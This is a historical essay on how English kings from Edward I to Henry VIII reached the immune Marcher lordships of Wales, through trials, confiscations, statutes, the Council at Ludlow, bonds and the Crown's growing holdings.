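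The judges replied that nobody could hold the March against the king. They added that when the common good was at stake, the king "stands in many cases above the law and the customs" of his realm, as Paul Vinogradoff translated it in his preface to *Oxford Studies in Social and Legal History* (Cam and Ehrlich, 1921). The judges put this to the lords as a group and then to each separately. Each said he would do nothing without the judgment of his peers.

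Vinogradoff warned against treating the Marchers' objection as great landowners protecting a privilege. Appeals to custom and to the judgment of one's peers used the language of Magna Carta, and he thought they were a useful check on arbitrary royal power. The abbot of Westminster, who was not a Marcher lord, objected in much the same way when royal judges summoned him without a proper writ, and he won his case. The Marchers' legal argument was reasonable, but accepting it would have left Hereford, who had obeyed the king and suffered for it, without a remedy.

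The case went ahead despite the refusal. The judges assembled a jury of twenty-four from the tenants of more obedient lords and from men brought in by royal officials. Verdun refused to supply any of his tenants, saying they had no duty to serve on a jury there. The jurors found that the raiders had taken more than a thousand cattle and set damages at £100. They held Gloucester responsible for the three raids but cleared him of robberies by outlaws living in the disputed hills.

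### The king's judgment

Edward then took over the case himself. At Michaelmas 1291 he sat at Abergavenny with his council of bishops, earls and barons. By then some of Gloucester's men had put plough-oxen to graze on the disputed land, and Hereford's constable at Brecon had driven the animals into Brecknock and killed some of the men. Hereford, who had not known about it beforehand, arrested those he thought responsible and ordered the return of the oxen, but only if Gloucester's side gave security that the land was his. The court was still considering who owned the land. The king's council decided that Hereford had taken the law into his own hands, and sent him to prison.

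The council also took Brecknock from Hereford. According to the record, it reasoned that his men had acted boldly because they expected the liberty of the March to save them from the penalty they would have faced elsewhere in the kingdom. He therefore deserved to be punished in his liberty, which had encouraged the offence, as well as in his person.

Gloucester attended this time and gave several excuses. He said the summons to the earlier hearing had been irregular, and the jurors were bound to be against him because they came from lands he and his father had conquered. The council answered that he should have come to court and objected there. He also said he had no time to pass on the king's ban before the first raid, and that the king still held Gloucester's lands at the time of the second. The council rejected these excuses too.

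Finally, Gloucester argued that the ban did not apply to the November raid. The king had issued it in January 1290, before the surrender and regrant, and Gloucester claimed that the regrant had given him a new legal status and so released him from any order addressed to him under the old one. The council replied that the king had given the order to the earl in person, not to his land, and that it bound him however he held his estates. The immunity kept royal officers out of Glamorgan, but according to the council it did not release the earl from a command the king had given him directly.

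Gloucester also went to prison. Both earls soon got out on bail, and the king gave his final judgment at Westminster in January 1292. Gloucester lost Glamorgan, with all his royal powers there, but only for his lifetime. Through the marriage that had tied Glamorgan to the Crown, Joan held the lordship jointly with him. She had done nothing wrong, and the council reasoned that he could forfeit only what was his. Hereford lost Brecknock for life as well. The council thought his offence less serious and took into account that his wife was related to the late queen.

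Gloucester and Hereford returned to prison until they bought their release with fines of 10,000 and 1,000 marks respectively. Gloucester's four bailiffs owed between 15 and 500 marks each. A royal keeper took charge of Gloucester's lordship of Glamorgan, and the sheriff of Herefordshire took charge of Hereford's lordship of Brecknock. In 1199, an earlier lord of Brecknock had kept a previous sheriff out of Bredwardine.

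The forfeitures were for life, but Edward gave both lordships back in July 1292, about six months later. The earls recovered their courts along with their lands, and the king's writ still did not run in either lordship. Morlais may have been an exception, since the records made after each earl's death do not list it. Morris supposed that Edward had kept the castle and the disputed strip. The Crown certainly held both in the early sixteenth century.

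Edward also used his advantage in the autumn of 1292 to persuade several Marcher lords, including Gloucester, to let him collect a tax of a fifteenth in their lands, though he had to promise that it would not set a precedent. Late in 1294 the Welsh of Glamorgan drove Gloucester out. Morris guessed that the earl's disgrace had encouraged his tenants to rise. Their leader, Morgan, said he was fighting the earl, not the king. When Edward arrived in June 1295, the rebels submitted to him and he took the lordship into his hands again.

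### Reaching a lord through his English property

The king could also reach a Marcher lord through his land in England. Although a sheriff could not deliver a summons in Glamorgan, he could deliver one at the lord's manor in an English county. If the lord stayed away, the sheriff could seize his property there and hold it until he came to court, a practice called distress. A law of 1278, printed in *Edward I: Statutes and Ordinances*, applied this method to private courts in England. If a lord did not come to show his right to hold such a court, the sheriff took it into the king's hands "in the name of distress", and the lord could not use it until he appeared.

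In Gloucester's case, Edward used the first half of this procedure. He ordered the sheriff of Berkshire to summon the earl to Ystradfellte, and the sheriff's evidence of the summons allowed the judges to find Gloucester in contempt. Morris, who followed the case closely through the court record, mentions no distraint on the earl's English lands. The final sentence covered Glamorgan and Brecknock, where the offences had taken place, but not his English lands.

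None of these accounts describes a distraint on English property during Edward's reign that forced a Marcher lord to answer for something he had done in the March. Earlier reigns offer better examples, such as Henry III's seizure of Corfham and Walter de Clifford's other English manors in 1233. Gloucester had a great deal to lose in England, and he may still have had his estates there in mind when he decided to come to Abergavenny.

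The king's officers could also intervene when a lord died. An entry on British History Online shows that after the death of John Tregoz, one of the lords who had refused the oath at Llanddew, they took his lands into the king's hands, valued them and sent the valuations to the chancery. Skeel described similar inquiries by a neighbouring county's escheator, but the entry does not prove that such an officer handled Tregoz's lands. In 1302 a single escheator was responsible for all of England south of the Trent, so Skeel's description probably fits later reigns better.

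Royal officers sometimes tried to enter the March. *Summons of Theobald de Verdun to answer for harbouring tenants* summarises a case from autumn 1291 in which the sheriff of Hereford went into Ewyas Lacy to serve the king's writs and some of Verdun's tenants drove him out by force. The king summoned Verdun before himself and his council to explain why he was sheltering the men, rather than sending the sheriff back with a larger party.

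That same autumn the prior of Llanthony accused Verdun of wrongs committed since the ban on private war. The king's court sentenced Verdun to prison and took Ewyas Lacy from him for life. He paid £500 for his release and had his lordship back by June 1292, after four months. As with the two earls, Edward made Verdun answer in person and seized his Marcher lordship but did not keep it.

### The challenge in Gower

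William de Braose, lord of Gower, was descended from the man King John had ruined. His position was weaker than Gloucester's had been because his family held Gower by a charter from John, and he might have to show what the king had granted. Braose had also been subject to the king's ordinary rights over land. When the judges met at Llanddew in March 1291, royal officials had still not handed over his inheritance after his father's death.

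Around 1300 the Crown questioned whether Braose was entitled to the full powers of a Marcher lord in Gower. The Crown seems to have argued that Gower came under the royal county of Carmarthen. Braose's tenants helped its case by complaining about how he treated them, which was the appeal from Gower that Skeel mentioned. In 1306 Braose gave his tenants a charter of liberties. But Gower kept its immunity, and within twenty years a dispute over who should inherit it started a war.

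### The opposition of 1297

Morris believed that Edward's success in the March brought on the political crisis of 1297. The king was at war with France and wanted to send an army to Gascony while he went to Flanders. The earls of Hereford and Norfolk, the hereditary constable and marshal of the army, refused to go, and then led the resistance to his taxes. While Edward was abroad, his government had to reissue Magna Carta and promise not to levy such taxes again without consent.

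The link is easiest to see in Hereford's case. He had been the injured party in 1290 and had asked for the king's justice, but the king ended up imprisoning him, fining him and taking over his lordship. Morris thought this treatment turned a resentful but obedient man into a rebel.

Norfolk was also a Marcher lord, but his grievance was different. During the Welsh war of 1294 Edward had sent him to south Wales and appointed another man to act as marshal of the army there. Norfolk protested, and Edward promised in writing that this would not harm his hereditary rights. Three years later Edward again wanted Norfolk to fight in a different place from the king.

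Gloucester, whom Edward had punished most heavily, was dead by then. Another lord with interests in the March, Geoffrey de Geneville, stayed loyal. So the events of 1291 probably help explain why Hereford was so ready to oppose the king, but they don't explain the whole crisis. Many barons who had never held land in Wales objected to the taxes and to serving abroad, and the promises that ended the dispute did not concern the March.

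## 1307–1471: confiscation, inheritance and lords who became kings

### The Clare inheritance

The last Gilbert de Clare, earl of Gloucester and lord of Glamorgan, died at Bannockburn in June 1314 without children. His sisters stood to inherit, but his widow said she was pregnant, and one chronicler wrote that people waited two years for the birth. *The Despenser War in Glamorgan* (1915) reports that most jurors in the local inquiries named the heirs as Eleanor, Margaret and Elizabeth, while others named an Isabella instead of Elizabeth. The London jurors would not name anyone while the widow might still have a child.

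Edward II, who had succeeded his father in 1307, held the estates in the meantime and used his rights over the marriages of heiresses to marry Margaret to Hugh Audley and Elizabeth to Roger Damory, both his favourites. Eleanor was already married to Hugh Despenser the younger. When the sisters divided the lands in 1317, Despenser got Glamorgan, Audley got Gwynllŵg (the district around Newport) and Damory got Usk.

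Under the division, Gwynllŵg was to answer only to the Crown. Despenser, whose castle at Cardiff was only a few miles away, moved in anyway. He made a sealed agreement with the Welsh community there, supposedly to protect the district and keep the king's peace in dangerous times, but according to the royal record he took oaths of loyalty from the tenants for his own use. Audley later gave up Gwynllŵg in exchange for manors in England.

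In 1318 Despenser became the king's chamberlain, which gave him control over who saw the king. He and his father also took royal officials into their own pay. *For King, Country and Patron* describes this as a network of influence throughout the government. But *The Despenser War in Glamorgan* found no evidence that he wanted his brothers-in-law's English estates. He was trying to base his power in south Wales, where a lord had far more control over his land than in England.

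### The quarrel over Gower

The lord of Gower, just west of Glamorgan, was still William de Braose, whom a later chronicler described as born very rich and wasteful with his inheritance. He needed money and bargained over the lordship with several of his neighbours. His daughter Aline had married John Mowbray at Swansea in 1298, when he was about eight. In 1320 Mowbray took possession of Gower under an agreement with his father-in-law, without asking the king for a licence.

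In England, a man who held land directly from the king needed a royal licence to pass it to someone else. Despenser argued that this rule also applied in Wales. The Marcher lords replied that the custom of their country required no licence. According to *Despenser War of 1321 Part One* (2007), Despenser declared that any baron who disagreed was guilty of treason. The chronicle behind this story says only that he scorned the law of the March and seemed to be accusing the barons of treason.

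*The Despenser War in Glamorgan* shows that Braose lived until 1326, so Despenser had at least an arguable case. If Braose had died in 1320, as one chronicler wrote, Mowbray would have inherited Gower through his wife, and there would have been no transfer to license. The historian Natalie Fryde also thought that the original grant had made Gower a royal lordship, which would have weakened any appeal to Marcher custom there. And the king had recently licensed another transfer of land in the March, so some lords had accepted that he could license them.

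The penalty was harder to justify. In 1327, after Edward's fall, the answer given in parliament was that land acquired without a licence had never been forfeit, and that the new holder should pay a reasonable fine. So even by the English rule, the king probably should have fined Mowbray and left him in possession.

Instead, Edward II confiscated Gower on 26 October 1320. The official who went to take it over reported a great crowd of armed Welshmen he did not know. On 1 January the king ordered the justice of Wales, Roger Mortimer of Chirk, to arrest Master Rhys ap Hywel for his part in the trouble outside Swansea. Mortimer was himself a Marcher lord, and within months his family was at war with Despenser.

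Despenser had told his neighbours that their custom could not bar the king, but he did not want a royal commission to weaken his own immunity. On 18 January he wrote to his own sheriff in Glamorgan to ask whether he should get a royal commission to arrest Rhys, and how to do so "saving our franchise".

### War, pardon and confiscation

The lords left court over the winter. In the spring of 1321 the king summoned them to Gloucester and then to Bristol, but Humphrey de Bohun, earl of Hereford, and Roger Mortimer of Wigmore, the justice's nephew, refused to come. *First Phase of the Despenser War*, a hobbyist's account on the website Great Castles, dates their eight-day attack on Despenser's lands to 4 May. The chroniclers agree that his castles fell with little effort. The attackers put Audley back into Gwynllŵg. They said they were acting for the Crown and the law of the realm, not against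 the king.

That August, a parliament surrounded by the lords' troops banished both Despensers. The king pardoned 441 of their enemies, including 103 on Damory's word and 60 on Mortimer's. Mowbray received a separate pardon for taking Gower without a licence, along with an order for its return. *The Despenser War in Glamorgan* points out that this was shrewd, because a pardon implied an offence. Edward kept alive his claim that a licence was required, even though he could refuse the lords almost nothing at the time.

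Edward recovered quickly. In the winter he led an army to the Severn, while Gruffydd Llwyd, a Welsh knight, raised the men of north Wales for the king and attacked the Mortimers from behind. Both Mortimers surrendered in January 1322. On 10 March Edward faced Hereford and Thomas, earl of Lancaster, across the Trent at Burton (King 2019, *‘War’, ‘Rebellion’ or ‘Perilous Times’?*). The earls retreated north. Hereford died in battle at Boroughbridge six days later, and the king had Lancaster and Mowbray executed.

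Edward I had taken Glamorgan and Brecknock for six months but left their lords' English estates alone. Edward II took everything the rebels had, in England and in the March, and gave much of it away. The younger Despenser received Gower and Brecknock and then acquired Usk. He also got custody of Mowbray's widow, the heiress to Gower. Denbigh, which Lancaster had held through his wife, went to Despenser's father, and Chirk went to the earl of Arundel.

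The king granted the confiscated lordships to favourites with their courts and immunity intact, although he could have put them under royal sheriffs. These privileges made the lordships worth having, and the main beneficiary guarded his own franchise closely. Royal writs therefore had no more force in the lordships than when rebels had held them.

### Roger Mortimer's return

Roger Mortimer of Wigmore had lost his lands and was serving a life sentence in the Tower of London when he escaped to France in August 1323. Queen Isabella went there on a diplomatic mission in 1325, and her eldest son followed. She refused to return to England while Despenser remained in power. In September 1326 she and Mortimer landed in Suffolk with a small army, and hardly anyone fought for the king.

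Edward and Despenser headed for Glamorgan. Its immunity had kept sheriffs out, but it could not stop an army when the tenants would not fight. Henry of Lancaster, the executed earl's brother, captured them near Llantrisant in November with the help of Rhys ap Hywel, the man Despenser had wanted to arrest. Isabella's party executed Despenser at Hereford. In January 1327 parliament accepted the king's fourteen-year-old son as Edward III in his place.

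Edward II removed Mortimer's reasons for obeying when he took all of his property. After 1292, Gloucester and Hereford both had lordships to lose if they defied the king again. Mortimer had none, and he had little hope of getting his lands back by submitting while Despenser controlled the king. A principal who takes everything an agent has can no longer threaten him with loss, and has to keep him locked up or out of reach of help.

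Losing everything gave Mortimer a motive for overthrowing Edward, but he needed allies to do it. King John had also taken everything from an earlier William de Braose, who died in exile within a year or so and never threatened the throne. Mortimer had the queen, the heir to the throne and foreign troops on his side, and the Despensers had made enemies all over England.

Mortimer then behaved much as Despenser had. He became earl of March in 1328 and took Denbigh, Chirk and other lordships. Edward III had him arrested in October 1330 and executed the next month, and again granted the lordships out. Chirk went back to the Arundel family, and Denbigh went to William Montagu, who had led the arrest. Between 1322 and 1331 Denbigh belonged in turn to Lancaster, the elder Despenser, Mortimer and Montagu, and each governed it as a Marcher lord.

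### How the immunity survived

Fourteenth-century lords defended their position in broader terms than their ancestors had. In 1319 the countess of Gloucester relied on an English statute in a dispute with the earls of Norfolk and Pembroke over a wardship belonging to Chepstow. The earls answered that people in Wales "do not use the laws and statutes of England". In 1391 the earl of Arundel reserved the right to add to or reduce the laws of his lordship whenever he pleased. Dodd found that Arundel had copied the wording from Edward I's Statute of Wales, where the king had reserved that right for himself.

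Dodd argues that kings tolerated this because March law was older than most of the common law, and because a king who needed the great Marcher families politically could not easily overturn it. The confiscations suggest another reason. Between 1322 and 1330 the Crown held nearly every important lordship at one time or another, so long-established rights were no longer much of an obstacle. But each government had supporters to reward, and it granted them the lordships unchanged.

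The lords were not consistent either. They had said that English statutes did not apply in Wales. But in about 1381, according to The National Archives' *Marcher lords of the Welsh marches, both prelates and other lords*, they asked parliament for a statute to stop judges in the region from using Welsh juries in accusations against English people, or English juries against Welsh people. No reply survives.

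### The statute of 1354

The statute of 1354 dealt with a different threat to the lords. In 1343 Edward III had given his eldest son, later known as the Black Prince, the Principality of Wales, the lands Edward I had taken from the Welsh princes. The prince's officers wanted money and began to claim authority over neighbouring lordships in the March. If they succeeded, the lords would have a new superior nearby, with permanent officials at Carmarthen and Caernarfon.

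Parliament settled the matter in a short chapter. In the title that Bowen prints, the lords were to be "attendant and annexed to the Crown of England", and not to the Principality. "Attendant" meant that they owed service directly to the king. Parliament presented this as the ancient position and added that it should hold whoever held the Principality, then or later.

It gives no reason, but the words about future holders suggest what worried parliament. If the lords had become the prince's tenants, their wardships, marriages, escheats and forfeitures would have gone to him instead of the king. A prince who quarrelled with his father could then have drawn on the castles and soldiers of the March as well as the Principality. The division of the Clare lands in 1317 had included a similar but smaller safeguard, putting Gwynllŵg under the Crown to keep it from falling under the lord of Cardiff.

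The statute protected the lords from the prince and protected the king's rights as their landlord, so both lords and king had reason to want it. It did not let royal writs into the March. The same parliament reversed the judgment against Roger Mortimer. His grandson, also called Roger, became earl of March and soon recovered Denbigh too.

### The people next door

The immunity did most harm to outsiders who dealt with the March. The citizens of Hereford complained in about 1327–1330 that when they traded in Wales, people there seized their goods for other Englishmen's debts. The National Archives' *Citizens of Hereford. King and council* records their claim that they had no remedy because the laws of England did not apply in Wales. The council agreed to write to the justiciar of Wales and the Marcher lords, telling them to prevent these seizures and give complainants swift justice. In the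 March, a trader therefore had to ask for help from the lord whose tenants had taken his goods.

Around the same time, the people of Shropshire asked the king to appoint five named men as keepers of the peace and to give them no other duties, because of the danger from the Welsh. The National Archives has no record of an answer.

Some victims got round the immunity by suing in the English courts. The evidence is a protest the lords made in about 1335, which survives as The National Archives' *Lords of the marches of Wales. King and council*. They complained that people were buying writs in the king's chancery over wrongs committed inside the lordships, which only the lords' own courts should have heard. They said that they and their tenants did not appear because they knew nothing of these lawsuits.

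When a defendant stayed away, an English court mainly either ordered the sheriff to take the income from his land or issued a writ of exigent. Under that writ, the sheriff called the defendant's name at five county courts in a row. A defendant who still did not appear became an outlaw and forfeited his goods. The lords said some of their people had lost income and others had lost land in this way.

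A sheriff could not seize anything inside a Marcher lordship, so these losses were presumably of property in England. The protest is therefore better evidence than anything from Edward I's reign that owning property in England exposed Marchers to English courts. Ordinary litigants were using this exposure against tenants as well as lords, apparently without the king having planned it. It is unclear how often this happened, because the lords had reason to exaggerate and gave no names or numbers.

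They asked for a general remedy. The king replied that any lord who felt wronged should explain how, and he would put it right. This committed him to nothing and let the lawsuits continue. The traders of Hereford had received an equally cautious reply a few years earlier. Edward III avoided ruling on the immunity in either case.

### Raids, reprisals and temporary laws

The border counties' complaints became more serious after 1400, when Owain Glyn Dŵr led a Welsh revolt that lasted more than a decade. Bowen's collection includes a series of Acts against Welsh raiders. One, from 1401, dealt with people from Wales who seized cattle and goods in the neighbouring English counties. Victims who asked for redress and did not get it could arrest anybody who came out of Wales, along with his goods, and hold him until somebody paid.

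The traders of Hereford had complained of much the same practice seventy years before, but now parliament approved it and it was used against people from the lordships. It put pressure on a lordship without sending a sheriff into it, but the man who lost his cattle or his freedom might have had nothing to do with the raid. Bowen cites the nineteenth-century historian Henry Hallam, who thought that legal reprisals had made conditions on the border worse.

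Indicted men and outlaws also crossed the border freely. According to an Act of 1444–5, they came to fairs and markets in Herefordshire, sometimes by night, traded there for two to four days, and went home before the sheriff could act. Parliament told the county's officers to raise the hue and cry, a general pursuit by everyone nearby, and to fine people who did not join in, but this could only work while the outlaws were in England.

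Raiders took people as well as animals, and the title of an Act of 1448–9 refers to "Welshmen who take away Englishmen". Some of the victims lived in the March. *The Pursuit of Justice and Inheritance from Marcher Lordships to Parliament* (2021) concerns Margaret Malefaunt, whose abduction in Gower in 1438 came before parliament in the winter of 1439–40. Although Gower had its own courts and gallows, her supporters had to petition the Commons of England.

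In 1442 parliament made it treason for Welshmen to take goods from people in the border counties, but only for six years. The counties wanted the law made permanent, but the National Archives' *Commons of Herefordshire, Gloucestershire, Shropshire, Somerset, Bristol and Cheshire* shows that in 1449 Henry VI extended it only until the next parliament. Petitions like this one give the English side and rarely distinguish Marcher raiders from those elsewhere in Wales. Still, the counties' repeated requests for stronger laws suggest that the earlier ones had not stopped the raids.

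The king's own tenants suffered too. In 1450 the inhabitants of the royal counties and lordships in Wales complained of people who carried off men, goods and cattle while pretending to collect debts. The National Archives' *People of the royal shires and lordships in Wales. Commons of parliament* lists the lordships of the duchy of Lancaster among the affected places. Parliament made such seizures a felony, again for a limited time. By then the Crown had owned those duchy lordships for half a century without bringing order to them.

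### The lordships that came with Henry IV

The Crown had acquired the duchy of Lancaster's lordships because their owner became king. The house of Lancaster descended from Henry III's son Edmund. By the late fourteenth century, John of Gaunt, duke of Lancaster, held Marcher lands including Monmouth, Kidwelly, Ogmore, and the three castles of Grosmont, Skenfrith and White Castle, which King John had once given to William de Braose. Gaunt's son Henry, the future king, had also gained Brecknock by marrying Mary de Bohun, one of the two heiresses of the last Bohun earl of Hereford.

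In 1398 Richard II sent Henry into exile. When Gaunt died in February 1399, the king seized the whole Lancaster inheritance. Henry landed in Yorkshire that summer, saying he had come for his inheritance, and by the end of September he had taken the throne as Henry IV. Like Mortimer, he was a great lord who had lost his lands and was free to look for support abroad.

Henry kept the duchy of Lancaster separate from the rest of the Crown's property, with its own chancellor, seal and officers. He was both king and lord in Kidwelly and Monmouth, but he governed them as lord, and his steward still held the courts rather than a sheriff. Henry could choose and dismiss the steward, which no earlier king could do in those lordships without first confiscating them.

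In 1421 Henry V redivided the Bohun lands with his cousin Anne, countess of Stafford, whose mother had been the other heiress. Brecknock passed from the Crown to Anne, and through her to the Stafford family.

### The Mortimer lands and Edward IV

The Mortimers built the largest collection of lordships in the March. After the restoration of 1354 they added to it by marriage, and by 1400 they held Denbigh in the north; Radnor, Maelienydd, Ceri and Cedewain in the middle; and Usk, Caerleon and Narberth in the south. They also held Clifford, whose lord had once made a royal messenger eat the king's letters. The last Mortimer earl of March died childless in 1425, and everything passed to his sister's son Richard, duke of York.

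Richard was also a possible heir to the throne, and by the 1450s he was the main opponent of Henry VI's government. In October 1459 his army broke up outside Ludlow and he fled to Ireland. The next month a parliament at Coventry condemned him and his sons as traitors and took all their lands. He came back in 1460, claimed the crown, and died in battle that December. His son Edward won at Mortimer's Cross, a few miles from the family's old castle at Wigmore, in February 1461 and became king as Edward IV in March.

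Three times in less than 140 years, a king took everything from a leading Marcher lord, and within five years that lord or his son had helped to depose that king. York was already in arms against the government when he lost his lands, but the seizure made compromise harder because he could now recover his position only by controlling the government. All three men had escaped abroad or to Ireland, and all three came back while the king was unpopular. When the Crown killed the lord, as it did with Lancaster and Mowbray, his heirs had to wait for someone else to rebel.

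Edward IV's accession in 1461 added the Mortimer lordships to those of Lancaster and made the Crown by far the greatest lord in the March. The Crown acquired the Mortimer lands for good because their owner became king. No king had planned this, and Henry VI had fought to prevent it. An earlier forfeiture, in 1459, had lasted less than a year. Bowen misses this when he writes that the estates of the earldom of March had become forfeit to the Crown by Henry VII's time.

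Edward IV left the immunity in place and continued to grant royal powers to Marcher lords. Davies, in *Kings, Lords and Liberties in the March of Wales, 1066–1272*, took a list of these powers from the chancery rolls of 1461–1467. In 1465 Edward separated Raglan from his own lordship of Usk and made it a new Marcher lordship for William Herbert, his chief supporter in Wales. Herbert was to keep order there for the king, but enemies of the new dynasty captured and beheaded him in 1469.

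## 1471–1543: the Council, the bonds and the end of Marcher jurisdiction

### The prince's council at Ludlow

William Herbert's death left Edward IV without a strong supporter to keep order in Wales. In July 1471, soon after recovering his throne from the Lancastrians, Edward appointed fifteen people to manage the Principality of Wales, the duchy of Cornwall and the county of Chester for his baby son, Prince Edward. They included the queen and both of the king's brothers. Earlier princes of Wales had councils too, but this one grew into a regional government, the Council in the Marches of Wales.

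In 1473 the king added ten members to the prince's council and sent the prince to live on the border, where he grew up at Ludlow Castle, the old centre of the Mortimer estates. John Alcock, a bishop, taught the boy and presided over the council, while the queen's brother, Earl Rivers, looked after him. The income from the prince's lands went into a chest with three keys, one each for the queen, Alcock and Rivers.

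The Council's power over crime came from a series of royal commissions, which Skeel traced in the chancery rolls. In January 1476 Edward IV authorised the prince to try serious crimes and call out armed men in Wales, the March and four English border counties. The prince's deputies could now act on both sides of the border, whereas a sheriff had to stop at the edge of his county. The Council was to meet the Marcher lords at Ludlow in March 1476 to discuss how to punish murderers and robbers. The king also ordered an inquiry into which private liberties he ought to take into his own hands. Skeel thought Edward made only a beginning with these measures, and he got little further in the troubled last years of his reign.

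In April 1478 the Council told the bailiffs of Shrewsbury to imprison any suspicious stranger who stayed two days without good reason, until he left or found people to guarantee his good behaviour. Skeel showed that the Council's members had been in office since 1471, though many later writers dated its foundation to this order.

### Henry VII revives the Council

The Council seems to have lapsed when Edward IV died in 1483 and his son left Ludlow. Henry VII, who won the crown in 1485, at first commissioned his uUncle Jasper Tudor and Sir William Stanley to hear cases in Wales and the March. In 1493 he gave his six-year-old son Arthur powers much like those of 1476, including the power to inquire into private liberties and seize them. By January 1494 Arthur had a council, and the king told the quarrelling towns of Bewdley and Kidderminster to bring any future dispute to it.

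Arthur went to the border in 1501, after marrying Catherine of Aragon, and died within five months of the wedding. His councillors stayed on under Bishop William Smyth, and from then on the Council did not need a prince in residence.

The Council also began to handle ordinary disputes for the king. In February 1521 Henry VIII sent it a complaint by Johane Brace against a priest, Henry Martin. He told the councillors to settle the matter according to "righte and good Conscience", so that nobody would trouble him with it again. Edward I had promised in 1275 to do right to anyone who complained from places where his writ did not run, but complainants had to reach the king first, whereas now a permanent body at Ludlow could hear them.

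In 1525 Cardinal Wolsey, Henry's chief minister, sent the nine-year-old Princess Mary to the border with new councillors. Their instructions said that the king's subjects there should no longer have to travel to Westminster for justice. Mary left in 1527, and the king broke up her household the next year to save money, but the councillors remained.

### Agreements with lords and bonds from tenants

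In July 1526 the king sent the Council further instructions about the "Lordships Royall", whose owners claimed royal powers. The councillors were to summon everyone who claimed such a lordship and bind him by indenture (a written agreement with a copy for each side), as various lords had been bound in Henry VII's time. The stated purpose was to have crimes inside the lordships punished. The councillors were also to hold *quo warranto* inquiries into private liberties. Edward I's judges had held such inquiries only in England.

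Skeel prints a letter from Henry VIII to Edward Stafford, duke of Buckingham, who had inherited Brecknock. The letter, written in June of some year before 1521, shows what the king expected a lord to do. The king wrote that, by custom, every man in the March aged between eighteen and seventy gave a bond to the chief officer of his lordship. Some men promised only to appear in court on a set day, and others promised good behaviour as well. Each found sureties, people who would have to pay if he broke his word.

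Henry had heard that hardly anyone in Buckingham's lordships had given a bond, and he blamed the duke's negligence for the murders and robberies there. He ordered Buckingham to take bonds, as had been done in Henry VII's reign, in Brecknock, Newport, Hay, Caus, Cantref Selyf and three other lordships, and to report by the end of August.

The sums appear in a set of royal orders for Brecknock from 1528. An ordinary man there could lose forty shillings if he failed to appear and another forty if he misbehaved. The king called these amounts mild and said he allowed them because the people had taken to farming and there were fewer criminals than before. Known offenders had to pledge more, and the officers decided how much.

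When a tenant broke his bond, the money went to the lord, so the tenants and their sureties carried the risk and the lord stood to gain from their offences. Neither the instructions of 1526 nor the letter to Buckingham mentions a sum that the lord would forfeit if he neglected his own duties under the arrangement.

### The marquess of Dorset's agreement

Henry VII made harsher agreements with individual noblemen, such as the one he made in June 1492 with Thomas Grey, marquess of Dorset, the queen's half-brother, which is summarised in British History Online's *Close Rolls, Henry VII* (1955). Dorset was not a Marcher lord, and all the estates named in the agreement were in England, so it shows how Henry controlled a nobleman he distrusted, but not what terms he set in the March.

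The king promised Dorset his favour and a pardon. In return Dorset had to transfer most of his lands to twelve trustees, including both archbishops and several of the king's closest advisers. The lands included manors in Lincolnshire and Leicestershire and everything he owned in Kent, London and Coventry. He kept two manors in Essex for himself and his wife. He also gave the king custody of his eldest son and the right to arrange the boy's marriage.

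Dorset promised not to commit treason and to report in writing any treason he heard of. The original document must have meant that the trustees would hold the lands for the king if Dorset broke his word, because a later clause says that if he did not offend during his lifetime, the transfer would become void at his death and the lands would descend as if it had never happened. The printed summary is muddled and seems to give the king the land if Dorset kept his promise.

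Dorset also bound himself in £1,000 and had to find guarantors for a total of £10,000. Buckingham, one of the richest men in England, had an income of a little over £6,000 a year. If the king asked for new guarantors, Dorset had three weeks to produce them. A list from that May names more than fifty people who answered for his loyalty, in sums from £50 to £1,000. They included bishops, abbots, knights and London drapers. The earl of Kent, whose family held the Marcher lordship of Ruthin, was among those who risked £1,000.

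All these people had a reason to watch Dorset and warn him against doing anything foolish. The king did not need to send an officer onto Dorset's estates or prove how they were run. The same method could in principle work on a lord whose lands were closed to sheriffs, provided that he or his friends had assets elsewhere from which the king could collect.

Another bond on the same roll is more closely connected to the March because it involved Sir Walter Herbert, whose family Edward IV had created the lordship of Raglan for. Herbert had been receiving money from the lands of his late brother, the earl of Huntingdon, and the king wanted it. Herbert and two other knights bound themselves to forfeit £100 if he did not pay. Royal officers could then raise the £100 in Herefordshire, where the sheriff had full authority. The bond shows the Crown using an English county to secure a debt from a Marcher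 family, but it had nothing to do with how the Herberts governed their lordships.

### Courts that never sat

Bonds to appear in court were of little use if the court did not try anyone. Many of the greatest Marcher lords lived elsewhere. Buckingham's main house, for example, was at Thornbury in Gloucestershire. T. B. Pugh, who published court rolls and accounts from the lordships of south Wales in 1963, found that absent lords often accepted money to end their great sessions early. These were visits by the lord's own judges to try serious cases. The judges opened the session, the tenants agreed to pay a lump sum, and the judges closed it.

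In Glamorgan, as Stradling and Mansel described, the payment also bought a pardon for felonies. This suited the lord, who received a predictable sum without having to collect hundreds of small fines, and it suited anyone awaiting trial for murder. Law-abiding tenants had to contribute to the payment, and those who were victims of crime lost the chance to see the offender tried.

Officers also let individual criminals pay to escape punishment. In the early 1530s Thomas Philips sent the king's minister Thomas Cromwell a list of proposed reforms for Wales. The first was to stop officers from taking fines for felony and murder.

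The Crown was in a weak position to complain because its own Welsh counties made similar payments. The people of Carmarthen and Cardigan paid 1,400 marks when a new king came to the throne and 700 marks every year. In January 1526, after courts at Westminster summoned some of them, they said they would not pay another groat if they lost their old liberties. Lord Ferrers, the king's chief officer in the area, called this the most serious thing to happen since he first knew Wales.

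### How many lordships the Crown held

By this time the Crown was lord of much of the March. Skeel counted the Crown's lordships under Henry VII by comparing the royal accounts with the places parliament named when it abolished the Marcher lordships in 1536.

| Source of the Crown's title | Lordships |
|---|---|
| Earldom of March (the Mortimer inheritance) | 22 |
| Other lordships in the royal accounts, including Pembroke, Brecknock, Bromfield and Yale, and Chirk | 19 |
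| Duchy of Lancaster | 7 |
| Cantref Selyf, Glynbough and Laugharne | 3 |
| Ruthin | 1 |
| Total | 52 |

Parliament named about 136 places, and the Crown held 52 of them, some 38 per cent, at one time or another during the reign. Eight of these belonged to Buckingham and were in royal hands only while he was a child. Without them the total is 44, or about a third. These percentages are rough, because the list mixes great lordships such as Denbigh with small townships and single parishes, and each counts as one.

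The accessions of 1399 and 1461 account for more than half of the total. Henry VII added several other large lordships. Jasper Tudor, who held Pembroke, died in 1495, and his earldom passed to the king's second son, the future Henry VIII. In the same year Sir William Stanley lost Bromfield and Yale, Chirk and his other lands for treason. Richard, earl of Kent, who had gambled away his fortune, sold Ruthin (also called Dyffryn Clwyd) to the king. After conquering Wales, Edward I had given his great men four lordships in the north, which were Bromfield and Yale, Chirk, Ruthin and Denbigh. Denbigh had come to the Crown with the Mortimer lands, so the Crown now had all four back.

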